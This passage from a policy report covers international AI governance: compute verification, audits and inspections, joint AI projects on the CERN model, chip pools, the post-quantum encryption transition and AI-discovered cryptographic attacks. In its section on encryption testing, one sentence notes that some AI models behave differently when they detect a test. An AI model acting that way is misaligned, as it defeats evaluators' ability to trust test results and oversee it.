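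The methods that are ready for use are much better at showing where chips are than what the chips are doing. Only the last two checks in the table cover use, and neither rates above medium. Researchers are working on cryptographic proofs of what a company trained and on chips that enforce limits themselves, but Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of these are ready. Governments could therefore verify a rule that chips stay in registered data centres sooner than a rule about which models companies may train there.

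### Choosing between audits and inspections

The two approaches differ mainly in whom the international staff examine. They overlap, since the agency proposed by Belfield would also certify national rules and the organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues could monitor companies on request.

| | Auditing regulators | Inspecting facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Time to set up | Six months after a summit to agree on the structure, in Trager and colleagues' plan | Probably years; the IAEA took about 13 to agree on its model inspection rules |
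| Response to a breach | The national regulator can act at once | The agency reports it, and governments then decide what to do |
| Intrusion | Auditors examine laws, records and officials | Inspectors enter companies' buildings |
| Cost | A small team for a week or two per country | Moderate for random visits, high for a permanent presence |
| Main weakness | A government can protect its own companies | Inspectors miss undeclared sites |

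An AI organisation would have to audit countries far more often than ICAO does. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits and follow-up checks in three years, enough to reach each of its 193 members about once every six years. Few countries have frontier developers, so auditors could visit those countries every year and the others less often.

The cost of inspections depends on how long inspectors stay. If each of the 50 random visits took four inspectors five days, the visits would require 1,000 working days a year, or ten inspectors each spending 100 days in the field. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at all 200 sites would take about 2,000 people, because each post needs about five people to cover every shift. For comparison, the IAEA spends more than €140 million a year on safeguards. Random visits backed by remote checks are therefore affordable, and governments could station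 inspectors permanently at only the few largest sites.

The choice also depends on the problem. Audits suit a country whose regulator is willing but weak, because they show the regulator what to improve. They would do little to reassure the United States and China, since each might suspect the other's regulator of hiding a national project. Each government would need to see the other's data centres. The Soviet Union and the United States addressed a similar distrust in a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases. A few mutual visits to declared data centres would need only both governments' consent and the companies' cooperation, so they could begin before other countries agreed on an agency.

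## Building the technology together and sharing access

Governments distrust one another's frontier projects partly because each builds its own or leaves the work to its own companies. Every member of a joint project would have staff working on it and a right to use the results. Supporters of this idea usually cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

### How CERN works

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. It now has 25 members, whose delegates sit on a council that decides what to build, adopts the budget and appoints the director-general. Each member has one vote, regardless of how much it contributes.

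Members' contributions to CERN depend mainly on national income. CERN puts the total for 2026 at 1,232 million Swiss francs, of which Germany pays 252 million (20 per cent) and Estonia 2 million (0.2 per cent). The 13 smallest contributors together pay about 12.5 per cent but have a majority of the votes. The Finance Committee, which advises the council, gives the large contributors some protection. The council needed only a simple majority to approve CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), but the committee's recommendation also needed the support of members that pay at least 51 per cent of all contributions. Germany, Britain, France and Italy pay 58 per cent, so together they could have blocked the recommendation.

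Members also plan their spending several years ahead. In 2026 the CERN Council approved a draft budget for 2027 and a strategy up to 2031. Associate members, such as India, Brazil and Ukraine, pay less and have no vote. When the war left Ukraine unable to pay, the Council waived its 2026 contribution of about a million francs and divided the cost among the full members.

CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Companies take part mainly as suppliers. CERN normally buys from the cheapest bidder that meets its specification, but it tries to spread contracts among its member states. If a country's firms have won little business compared with what the country pays CERN, one of them can win a supply contract by matching the lowest bid, provided its original bid was no more than 20 per cent higher. This makes it easier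 for governments to defend their contributions at home.

### What particle physics had and AI lacks

CERN's physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, and no member lost money or security by making the result public. But the weights of a frontier AI model are worth billions of dollars and may be useful to an army, so a joint AI project would have to share them among its members and keep them secret from everyone else. If each member kept a copy, the weights would be only as safe as the least secure site.

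CERN also had no commercial rivals, because no company could have made money from finding the Higgs boson. A joint AI project would compete for chips and staff with companies that can outspend it. The yearly contributions of all CERN's members total less than a twentieth of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026.

Physicists can also wait longer than AI developers can. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it started up 14 years later, in 2008. An AI project that took that long to produce its first model would be useless. CERN's members hope to decide by 2028 whether to build a larger accelerator, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

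Airbus is a closer precedent because its members wanted something to sell. European governments lent aircraft makers money for new models and recovered it from sales, and the companies divided the work among themselves. Airbus became a successful competitor to Boeing, but this took decades and led to a 17-year dispute with the United States over subsidies.

### Three proposals for joint frontier AI

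*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for such a project. Its 29 contributors, who include Yoshua Bengio, address "bridge powers", their term for mid-sized economies that have good researchers and some compute but cannot stay at the frontier alone. The paper does not name the project's founding members.

Their economic argument is sound. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not, so ten countries that train one model together pay for training once instead of ten times. They project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They warn that these projections are unreliable. The training figures also leave out salaries,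 and a developer may need several runs a year.

Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and a director free to act quickly would run most of the work at a few central sites. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Licences could go to every member or depend on what each had contributed. Local companies would get cheap access to the basic model and adapt it for their customers, and some might supply data in return.

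Contributions in kind can delay a project. Members of the international fusion reactor ITER, for example, supply most of its parts. They originally expected it to start up in 2016, but a 2024 schedule moved the start of research to 2034. An AI partnership would do better to collect money and let the director buy what the project needs.

The shortage of chips is harder to solve. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips across the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, compared with 1.08 million in the United States and 231,000 in China. The count covers only known clusters, but 79,000 is less than 5 per cent of the number Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using two months later. The EU's plan for five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each would help, but American companies would sell most of those chips, so the US government could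 still interrupt the supply.

The supply of talent looks better, though perhaps not as good as the memo suggests. The memo reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who grew up in Canada or France and now work in California. A partnership would have to persuade them to leave some of the best-paid jobs in the world.

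European organisations had gained access to Anthropic's programme for defending software only ten days before the US export-control order of June 2026 cut them off from the Mythos model until 1 July. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz (who also worked on the *Blueprint*) and Andersson Lipcsey cite this case and argue that even reliable access would give Europe no say in how companies train and control their models.

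The partnership would start with a small group of countries that contribute different things. Sweden, for example, has low-carbon electricity and researchers. Newer techniques let data centres in several countries work on the same training run, so the partners would not need one enormous site. But nobody has demonstrated the most promising of these techniques at the scale of the largest models. Europe also has only about a tenth of the computing power of the United States, and connecting its data centres would not add to that.

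A project costing billions a year is expensive insurance against an interruption of less than three weeks. Governments could instead keep a good open-weight model in reserve and accept that it would be some months behind the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the supply of open-weight models may end, because governments will stop companies from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough. Whether a partnership is worth the money therefore depends largely on whether open-weight models stay close to the frontier and remain legal to publish.

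Belfield's plan includes the United States, which has the chips. It would train frontier models together with its allies and companies at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, increase the investment if it went well, and then add the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield expects the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 to need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. He expects investment to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

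| | *Blueprint* (2025) | Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) | Belfield (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Mid-sized economies, not named | A few countries at first, perhaps including Sweden | The United States and its allies |
| Cost | Several billion dollars per model by 2028, plus tens of billions for infrastructure | No estimate | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 |
| Control of the models | The founders choose; licences to members are the working assumption | Members share access and the main decisions | Governments and companies together |
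| Role of companies | Adapt the models and perhaps supply data | Not specified | Partners, whose own frontier projects would merge into the joint one |

Belfield's proposed partnership would have enough chips and engineers, but the United States needs partners less than any other country does. Its companies would also have to give up projects in which they have invested tens of billions of dollars. The allies would depend on a US-led project instead of on American companies, which is an improvement only if they get votes and a guaranteed right to use the models.

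### What each member pays and gets

In a hypothetical example, four countries run a computing cluster that costs $2 billion a year, and they pay in proportion to national income. For half the year the cluster trains a joint model, and every member receives a full copy. For the other half, members use the cluster for their own work. They divide a fifth of that time equally and the rest according to contributions. Country A, which pays 60 per cent of the cost, therefore gets 0.8 × 60 + 5 = 53 per cent of the time reserved for members' own work.

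| Member | National income | Pays for the joint model | Pays for computing time | Value of the time it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 billion | $600 million | $600 million | $530 million |
| B | $1,500 billion | $300 million | $300 million | $290 million |
| C | $400 billion | $80 million | $80 million | $114 million |
| D | $100 billion | $20 million | $20 million | $66 million |
| **Total** | **$5,000 billion** | **$1,000 million** | **$1,000 million** | **$1,000 million** |

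D pays $20 million for a model that cost $1 billion. A loses $70 million on the computing time but saves $400 million compared with training the model alone, so it also gains, provided it would otherwise have trained one. If A only wanted computing time, it would do better to buy its own chips.

If B left and the others wanted to keep the cluster, A's yearly bill would rise by 43 per cent, from $1,200 million to about $1,714 million. CERN's members could easily cover Ukraine's million francs, but few finance ministers would accept an increase this large. An agreement should therefore require members to give several years' notice before leaving.

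Voting rules matter as much as funding. With one vote each, the three smaller countries could overrule A, which pays most of the bill. If decisions also needed the support of members paying 51 per cent of the bill, as in CERN's Finance Committee, A could block any decision. Every voting rule either lets A block a decision or lets the other three pass it without A. The members could instead apply the 51 per cent requirement only to the budget and give each country one vote on everything else.

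### Whether a joint project would slow the race

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership would have less reason to race because it would not need quick profits. They say it could compete for researchers by being more responsible than the companies, and that its members would have more influence over global rules. But they also urge members to act before it is too late and promise them stronger armies and more competitive industries, which are common reasons to race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default.

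A rough calculation, again with invented figures, helps to compare these effects. Suppose five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A sixth, equally careless developer raises it to 26 per cent. To offset that increase, the newcomer's influence would have to cut the risk from each of the other five from 5 to 4 per cent. If the newcomer's risk were only 1 per cent, a cut to 4.8 per cent would be enough.

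A careful newcomer therefore needs only a little influence to offset the risk it adds, but it could just as easily lead the others to take more risks. Stafford and colleagues found that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and a partnership that nearly caught up with the leaders would make the competition closer. One that stayed a year behind would put less pressure on the leaders, but it would also have less influence on them and less to offer its members.

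Merging projects avoids adding a competitor. If the five developers became one project with a 5 per cent risk, the overall risk would fall to 5 per cent. Belfield's plan would move allies towards such a merger, but China might see a single American-led project as a reason to go faster.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a single international facility for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and a ban on developing it anywhere else. This would end the race to build AGI if every government obeyed, but enforcing the ban would require the inspections that a joint project was supposed to make less necessary. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare such a monopoly with verification and with limits on the spread of AI, and conclude that it is too early to tell which is most feasible.

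Governments could also restrict a joint project to safety research. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would bring together leading researchers and engineers. Its results would be much easier to share, as CERN's are, because most developers gain when a competitor's model becomes easier to control. Companies would still have to give the project access to their frontier models, and some safety techniques also make a model more useful and so easier to sell. Even so, the project would add no competitor at the frontier and would cost far less than building a frontier model.

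### Regional pools of AI chips

Many countries that have no plans to reach the frontier still need computing power for research, hospitals or models in their own languages. The regional pools proposed at the Bridgetown summit are meant for them. Xinhua reports that governments, businesses and philanthropies would provide the chips together, but the participants did not say how much each would pay. A month earlier, Nigeria had proposed an African pool for research that no country on the continent could manage alone, according to *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work* (Whitehead, 2026).

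The EU and 38 participating countries jointly fund EuroHPC, a network of supercomputers in several countries that public and private users can apply to use. Entrepreneur Middle East's *Sovereign AI Will Run Faster on Shared Compute* gives EuroHPC's budget for 2021 to 2027 as at least €8.2 billion. The article was written by people who sell shared computing, but it gives a good reason for pooling: a country that buys enough chips for its busiest week leaves many of them idle for the rest of the year.

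Poorer regions have the beginnings of a network but little equipment. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that 27 centres in five regions belong to a UN-supported network for building AI skills. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including buildings and cooling, the whole $3 billion that Guterres wants for his fund would buy 75,000 chips, or 15,000 for each of five regions, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

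A pool of that size would be very useful to researchers. If its chips were as fast as H100s, it could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 19 days, so its operator would need to know who its users are and limit very large jobs. The members would also have to agree that the country hosting the chips could not cut the others off during a dispute.

### The Open Quantum Institute

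CERN hosts the Open Quantum Institute, a small experiment in sharing access to quantum computers. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that the Swiss government helped set up, developed the institute and still co-chairs its advisory committee. The bank UBS supports the institute financially. Its pilot phase at CERN began in March 2024 and is due to end in 2026. The institute requires participants to make the results of their joint work openly available.

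Companies give the institute's users online access to their quantum computers and to simulators of them. The institute does not build its own. Qilimanjaro Quantum Tech joined on these terms in late 2025, according to The Quantum Insider's *Qilimanjaro Joins CERN's Open Quantum Institute to Expand Access* (2025). Countries can use machines they could not afford, and the owners can refuse dangerous jobs, but the users depend on the companies' goodwill.

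The users are teams of researchers, companies, UN agencies and charities working on problems such as disease, hunger and climate change. The Open Quantum Institute had supported 19 projects by September 2025, according to its *From ideation to proof of concept* (2025). In May 2025, panels of 42 experts assessed eight of them and chose one to go forward to a simulator, gave four more time and ended three. The chosen team is looking for chemical compounds that could become new antibiotics.

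One success out of eight partly reflects strict reviewing, but it also suggests that a lack of machines is not the main obstacle. Few useful problems suit a quantum computer. Lupa.cz's *Kvantový procesor s tisíci qubity, oprava AI modelů bez přetrénování, hybridní qubity* describes a study by researchers from the institute, Google, Microsoft and others that identified 24 computing tasks where a large quantum advantage is plausible. The researchers recommend starting with tasks whose mathematics suits the machine and then looking for uses. The institute's projects mostly start from a social problem and then look for a quantum method, which makes failure more likely.

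Training people may therefore be a better use of a small budget than buying machines. The institute runs programming contests and courses in regions with little quantum research. Researchers from five Southeast Asian countries also agreed in 2024 to work together on training and on quantum applications that matter locally. Choong, Mohd Shah and Yap (2025), in *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem*, argue that most countries in the region cannot afford to develop quantum computing, communication and sensing all at once, and would do better to specialise and share.

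Public money can make access more dependable because users don't have to rely on a company's donation. Since July 2026, researchers, public bodies and companies across Europe have been able to use EuroHPC's quantum computers in the same way as its supercomputers, according to SRCE's *Open Access to the European Quantum Computing Infrastructure* (2026). A researcher in Nairobi or Bridgetown still depends on company donations for access.

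## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Almost all organisations rely on encryption that a large quantum computer could break, though few will ever use such a computer. Governments, companies and academics have been working to replace that encryption since 2016, without a treaty. Cryptographers from many countries competed to design new methods under rules set by NIST, the American standards agency, and governments and companies are now installing the winning methods. Discoveries by AI companies in late 2026 were the hardest test of this arrangement so far.

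### How public-key encryption works and fails

Two people who share a secret key can encrypt their messages with it, but strangers on the internet have no safe way to send each other a key. Public-key encryption solves this with two linked keys. A bank publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to the bank, and keeps the other secret to decrypt those messages. In practice, a browser and a bank's server use public-key methods only to agree on a shared secret key, then use that key to encrypt the data they exchange. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which prove that a software update or an electronic passport is genuine.

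RSA, one of the two main public-key methods, uses remainders. Suppose a bank picks the prime numbers 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. A customer who wants to send the number 4 calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The bank calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. The exponent 7 is the bank's private key, and anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out that key. Real keys use products of more than 600 digits, which no ordinary computer can split.

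Shor's algorithm finds a number's two prime factors by using a repeating pattern of remainders. For example, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 leave remainders of 10, 1, 10 and 1 when divided by 33, so the pattern repeats every two steps. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 10. The numbers on either side of it, 9 and 11, share the factors 3 and 11 with 33. For the numbers used in real encryption keys, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can detect its length.

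A variant of the algorithm breaks the other main method, elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem, the discrete logarithm. Encryption with a shared secret key is much safer. NIST expects its approved shared-key methods to survive if they have at least 128 bits of security, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Only public-key methods therefore need replacing, though nearly every secure connection starts with one.

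### Why waiting for the machine is too late

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of a bank that sends customers' passport images and face scans to a company that checks identities. If an attacker later decrypts the scans, customers can't change their faces the way they could change a stolen password.

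Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and a code-breaking machine arrives in *z* years. Some data will be exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

If *x* = 10, *y* = 7 and *z* = 12, the organisation sends its last data under the old encryption in year 7, and that data must stay secret until year 17. A quantum computer able to break that encryption arrives in year 12, so the data is exposed for 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 years. Data sent earlier is exposed for less time, or not at all.

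| Sent under the old encryption | Must stay secret until | Exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 10 | 0 years |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | 0 years |
| Year 5 | Year 15 | 3 years |
| Year 7 | Year 17 | 5 years |

To avoid any exposure, the organisation would have to finish within two years, which few could do. NIST reports that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the published standard to full use. If this one took 15, the machine would arrive three years before the organisation finished. An attacker could then read new messages as they were sent, and the last data sent under the old encryption would be exposed for the full ten years it had to stay secret.

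Replacing signatures is less urgent than replacing key agreement, because nobody can use a quantum computer to forge a signature until a powerful enough one exists. This partly explains why the US government wants to replace key agreement in its most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. The exception is equipment that is hard to update, such as a device that relies on one fixed key to verify its software for its whole life.

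The arrival date, *z*, is the least certain of the three numbers, and estimates of how large a machine is needed have been shrinking. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and the Swedish cryptographer Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA with a common 2,048-bit key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits and less than a week. In March 2026 Google estimated that breaking elliptic curves, which are easier to break than RSA, would take fewer than 500,000 qubits and a few minutes. The same month, researchers from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic calculated that a machine using single atoms as qubits could break them with about 26,000 qubits, though it would need days. A paper on 23 November used AI to make the attack on RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC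 Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

Quantum computers that could break encryption exist only as designs. Google's design needs about 17 times as many logical qubits as the 70 in the machine that made news in 2026. But most of the reduction in estimated requirements came from better mathematics and error correction. Such advances can bring forward the date when encryption could be broken without any visible change in the hardware, and export controls on quantum hardware cannot stop them.

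### How NIST chose the new methods

NIST ran its selection as a public contest.

1. In 2016 it published its criteria and invited anyone to submit a design.
2. By the deadline in November 2017 it had received 82 designs from 25 countries. It accepted 69 as complete and published them in full.
3. Over three rounds, cryptographers everywhere tried to break the designs. NIST cut the field to 26 and then to 15, seven of them finalists.
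4. It chose four winners in July 2022, published drafts for comment and issued the first three final standards in August 2024.
5. Technical bodies then wrote the new methods into the protocols that connect browsers, servers and phones, and companies installed them.

The attacks eliminated designs that had looked sound for years. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM used a laptop to recover a secret key from Rainbow, one of the three finalists for signatures, in a weekend. That summer two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering as an additional standard, in about an hour on a single processor core. Both failures embarrassed the designers but did little other harm, because no bank or government yet depended on either method.

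Two of the three standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to solve a problem much like finding the grid point closest to a given spot. The third, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint. Lattice methods are fast but have to send more data. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic curve.

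To rely less on lattices, NIST opened a second contest for signatures in 2022. *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization* (Smith, 2026) reports that nine candidates remained by May 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on one of them, HAWK, that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The model took about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. The contest handled the AI's discovery as it would a human one. Anthropic announced the result on NIST's public forum the day it published the paper, and HAWK's designers withdrew it later that summer.

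### Who has switched, and by when the rest must

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, protected 35 per cent of its human visitors' connections with post-quantum encryption in March 2025, and more than half by the end of October. Most of those people did nothing to get this protection, because Google had turned the new method on by default in Chrome in 2024 and other browser makers did the same. A browser that supports the new method uses the old one with servers that don't, so browser makers and server operators could switch without waiting for each other.

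These figures make the world look better prepared than it is. They cover key agreement but not signatures, and a few companies could produce them with software updates. An organisation's own systems are harder to convert, because it must first find everywhere it uses encryption. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* cites a report that only 27 per cent of companies are on course to be ready in time. US government auditors found in October 2026 that federal agencies were also inadequately prepared and that some had not fully identified their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

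Official timetables agree on 2035 as the end date and differ on the steps before it.

| | Early step | Most important systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | Support the current web security protocol, TLS 1.3, by January 2030 | Keys by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | 2035 |
| United Kingdom (guidance) | Find vulnerable systems and plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
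| European Union (targets) | Start by the end of 2026 | 2030 | 2035 |

NIST also plans to "deprecate" the old methods after 2030, meaning that users keep them at their own risk, and to forbid them under its standards after 2035. Federal agencies must meet these deadlines, which also influence many other organisations because software makers rarely build a separate version for the government.

Other governments mostly follow NIST's choices, though they have no duty to. A table in *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, which the mobile operators' trade association GSMA maintains, lists Italy and New Zealand as using NIST's algorithms. France and Germany accept these algorithms but are open to others, and the Netherlands recommends them along with two methods that NIST has not standardised. Malaysia is developing its own algorithms, as are South Korea and China, which have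 held contests or calls for designs.

### The G7 call and the EU Quantum Act

On 3 September 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries asked governments and companies to treat the quantum threat as near-term in every sector. France's agency, ANSSI, led the work, and the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency supported it. The call has five priorities: greater awareness; national strategies that include an adequate supply of products; research; partnerships between government, industry and universities; and the addition of post-quantum encryption to cybersecurity requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to limit the cost by buying quantum-safe products when they replace equipment anyway.

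The G7's call is soft law, and only its last priority would compel anyone to act. France has gone further at home. From 2027, ANSSI will stop vetting security products that lack quantum-safe encryption, and by 2030 some public purchases will require it. Manufacturers that want to sell to the French government therefore have a deadline, which probably matters more to them than the G7's call.

The European Commission wants to use purchasing in the same way across the EU. Its Quantum Act, proposed on 25 November, would require post-quantum encryption in certain digital purchases by public administrations. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, the requirement would cover purchases that begin at least six months after the law takes effect. It would depend on how critical the system is, how sensitive its data are and how much the change costs. Public bodies would not have to replace all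 their existing equipment. A buyer that could not find a suitable product would have to write a plan for switching later. The Commission could tighten the rules as the technology changed.

The exception is reasonable, but buyers could abuse it because a plan costs less than a product. The start date is also uncertain. IO+'s *EU Quantum Act* (2026) puts the expected start of the purchasing rules at around 15 June 2027, but the law would have to take effect by mid-December 2026 to meet that date, and the European Parliament and the member states have only just received the proposal.

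The act also aims to build a European industry, which could interfere with its first purpose. To that end, when public bodies buy quantum technology itself, they could choose only suppliers under EU control or from approved partner countries. This rule does not help protect a hospital's records.

### What happened when an AI company attacked the new standards

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the foundation of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An unreleased Claude model had found the results. The most important result is an algorithm that lets a quantum computer solve some of the underlying problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had believed.

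Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks earlier, and the US government also received drafts. Twenty-one researchers from universities and companies launched the Cryptography Incident Review Group on 29 November. Its members serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose newly found weaknesses and warn the people affected, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The group published its verdict on the same day as Anthropic's papers.

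The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack would need vastly more computation to break the current standards than older attacks do, and those are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few.

An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n*, and a new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n*² steps. At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one 2¹⁰¹⁶. The new attack takes fewer steps only when *n* exceeds about 1,020. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) describes a further protection in the real standards. The actual attack gains its advantage as the building blocks of the lattice grow, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each block at size 256 and add more blocks for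 more security.

The group expects others to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to continue the switch, choose the highest security level their systems can support, and build systems that let them replace a method quickly. It also recommended hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both, and asked NIST to standardise additional methods with more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

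One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped to design both standards and so had a stake in the verdict. But others agreed with it. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to keep to its existing timetable, because the attack would need resources beyond "any realistic future computer". NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch. It will also publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods, but has not given the dates.

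The technical review worked well, but the public communication was poor. Rumours that an AI company had broken the internet's encryption spread for days before the release. Charles Hoskinson, who founded the cryptocurrency Cardano, said he had been briefed, and he posted the main paper's title in scrambled form. Others had unscrambled it by the next morning, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked afterwards why it was left to people like him to reassure the public (The Block, *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026). A short notice from Anthropic or NIST that no system in use was at risk would have prevented much of this.

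### The discoveries that stayed secret

A more serious case followed two days later, on 2 December, when three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked organisations to upgrade faster, and eight large technology companies supported them. British officials confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026).

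Nobody has officially named the weakened method. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that P-256, a very common elliptic curve, was broken. Cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the promised level of security. Another specialist, Filippo Valsorda, inferred from the NSA's advice that the attack may work on ordinary computers. On 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256. The evidence is circumstantial, but two browser makers would be unlikely to abandon a widely used method because of a rumour.

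If Valsorda is right, *z* in Mosca's inequality no longer depends on quantum hardware. If a practical attack came in five years instead of 12, and the other earlier figures stayed the same, it would arrive two years before the organisation finished switching. The last data protected by the old encryption would be exposed for all ten years that it had to stay secret.

There are good reasons to keep the details of an attack secret until people have replaced the encryption method it breaks. But without knowing which method is affected, a bank in Nairobi cannot decide which systems to change first. Soghoian worries that organisations will rush the work and cause outages. He also points out that outsiders cannot know whether the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, had already found the weakness and kept it secret.

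### Why this has gone better than AI rule-making

Replacing encryption is mainly a coordination problem, because governments and companies want much the same thing. A company that adopts better encryption protects its own customers and loses nothing to a rival, whereas an AI developer that slows down may lose its lead. Intelligence agencies are the exception, since they gain when other countries' encryption stays weak.

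Encryption methods are also easy to test. Nobody can prove that a method will never fail, but recovering a key shows that it has. An encryption algorithm works the same way under test as in use, whereas some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Its designers can also publish it in full, and they have reason to, because customers distrust a method that nobody has tried to break. AI developers keep their models' weights secret for commercial and security reasons, so outsiders can't attack the models in the same way.

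Finally, NIST ran the whole process, and most countries trusted it enough to take part. It had to regain that trust after 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a weakness in one of NIST's standards, a random number generator. NIST withdrew the standard the following year. The contest was open to foreign entrants and attacks on the entries were published, so sceptics could check the result without trusting NIST. No body that tests frontier AI gives outsiders a similar way to check its results.

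The arrangement is weakest where it depends on money and staff. Vendors must have their encryption products tested before selling them to US federal agencies, and a NIST official told CyberScoop that the testing queue would be shorter if NIST had not recently lost staff. Poorer countries have even fewer specialists, and their old encryption also exposes the messages their partners send them.

It also has no rule for disclosing weaknesses. Anthropic took its HAWK attack to a public forum and its lattice results to a group of volunteers, while the discoveries announced in December went to the US government. The company made each of these choices itself. In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, Bill Wright, who handles government affairs for the data-storage company Everpure, calls for a formal US government-wide process for evaluating and disclosing such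 weaknesses. That would help American agencies, but other countries would still learn only what the US government chose to tell them. Warning every government at once would be fairer, but any of them could use the weakness to read other countries' messages until the repairs were finished.

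## Controlling exports of quantum hardware

While organisations replace encryption that quantum computers could break, governments are trying to stop rivals from buying those computers. They use export controls, which are national rules that require a licence to sell or send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. EU member states, South Korea and the United States have adopted such controls on quantum computing since 2023, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

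### What a company has to do

Suppose a Finnish company wants to sell a quantum computer to a university in Brazil.

1. The company compares the machine with the EU's list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. If the machine matches an entry, the company needs a licence.
2. It applies to its national authority. In Finland this is the Ministry for Foreign Affairs, under an act published on Finlex, the state's legal database.
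3. The company and the ministry check the end user. The university declares what it will do with the machine and promises not to pass it on, and officials look for signs that the real customer is someone else, such as a foreign army.
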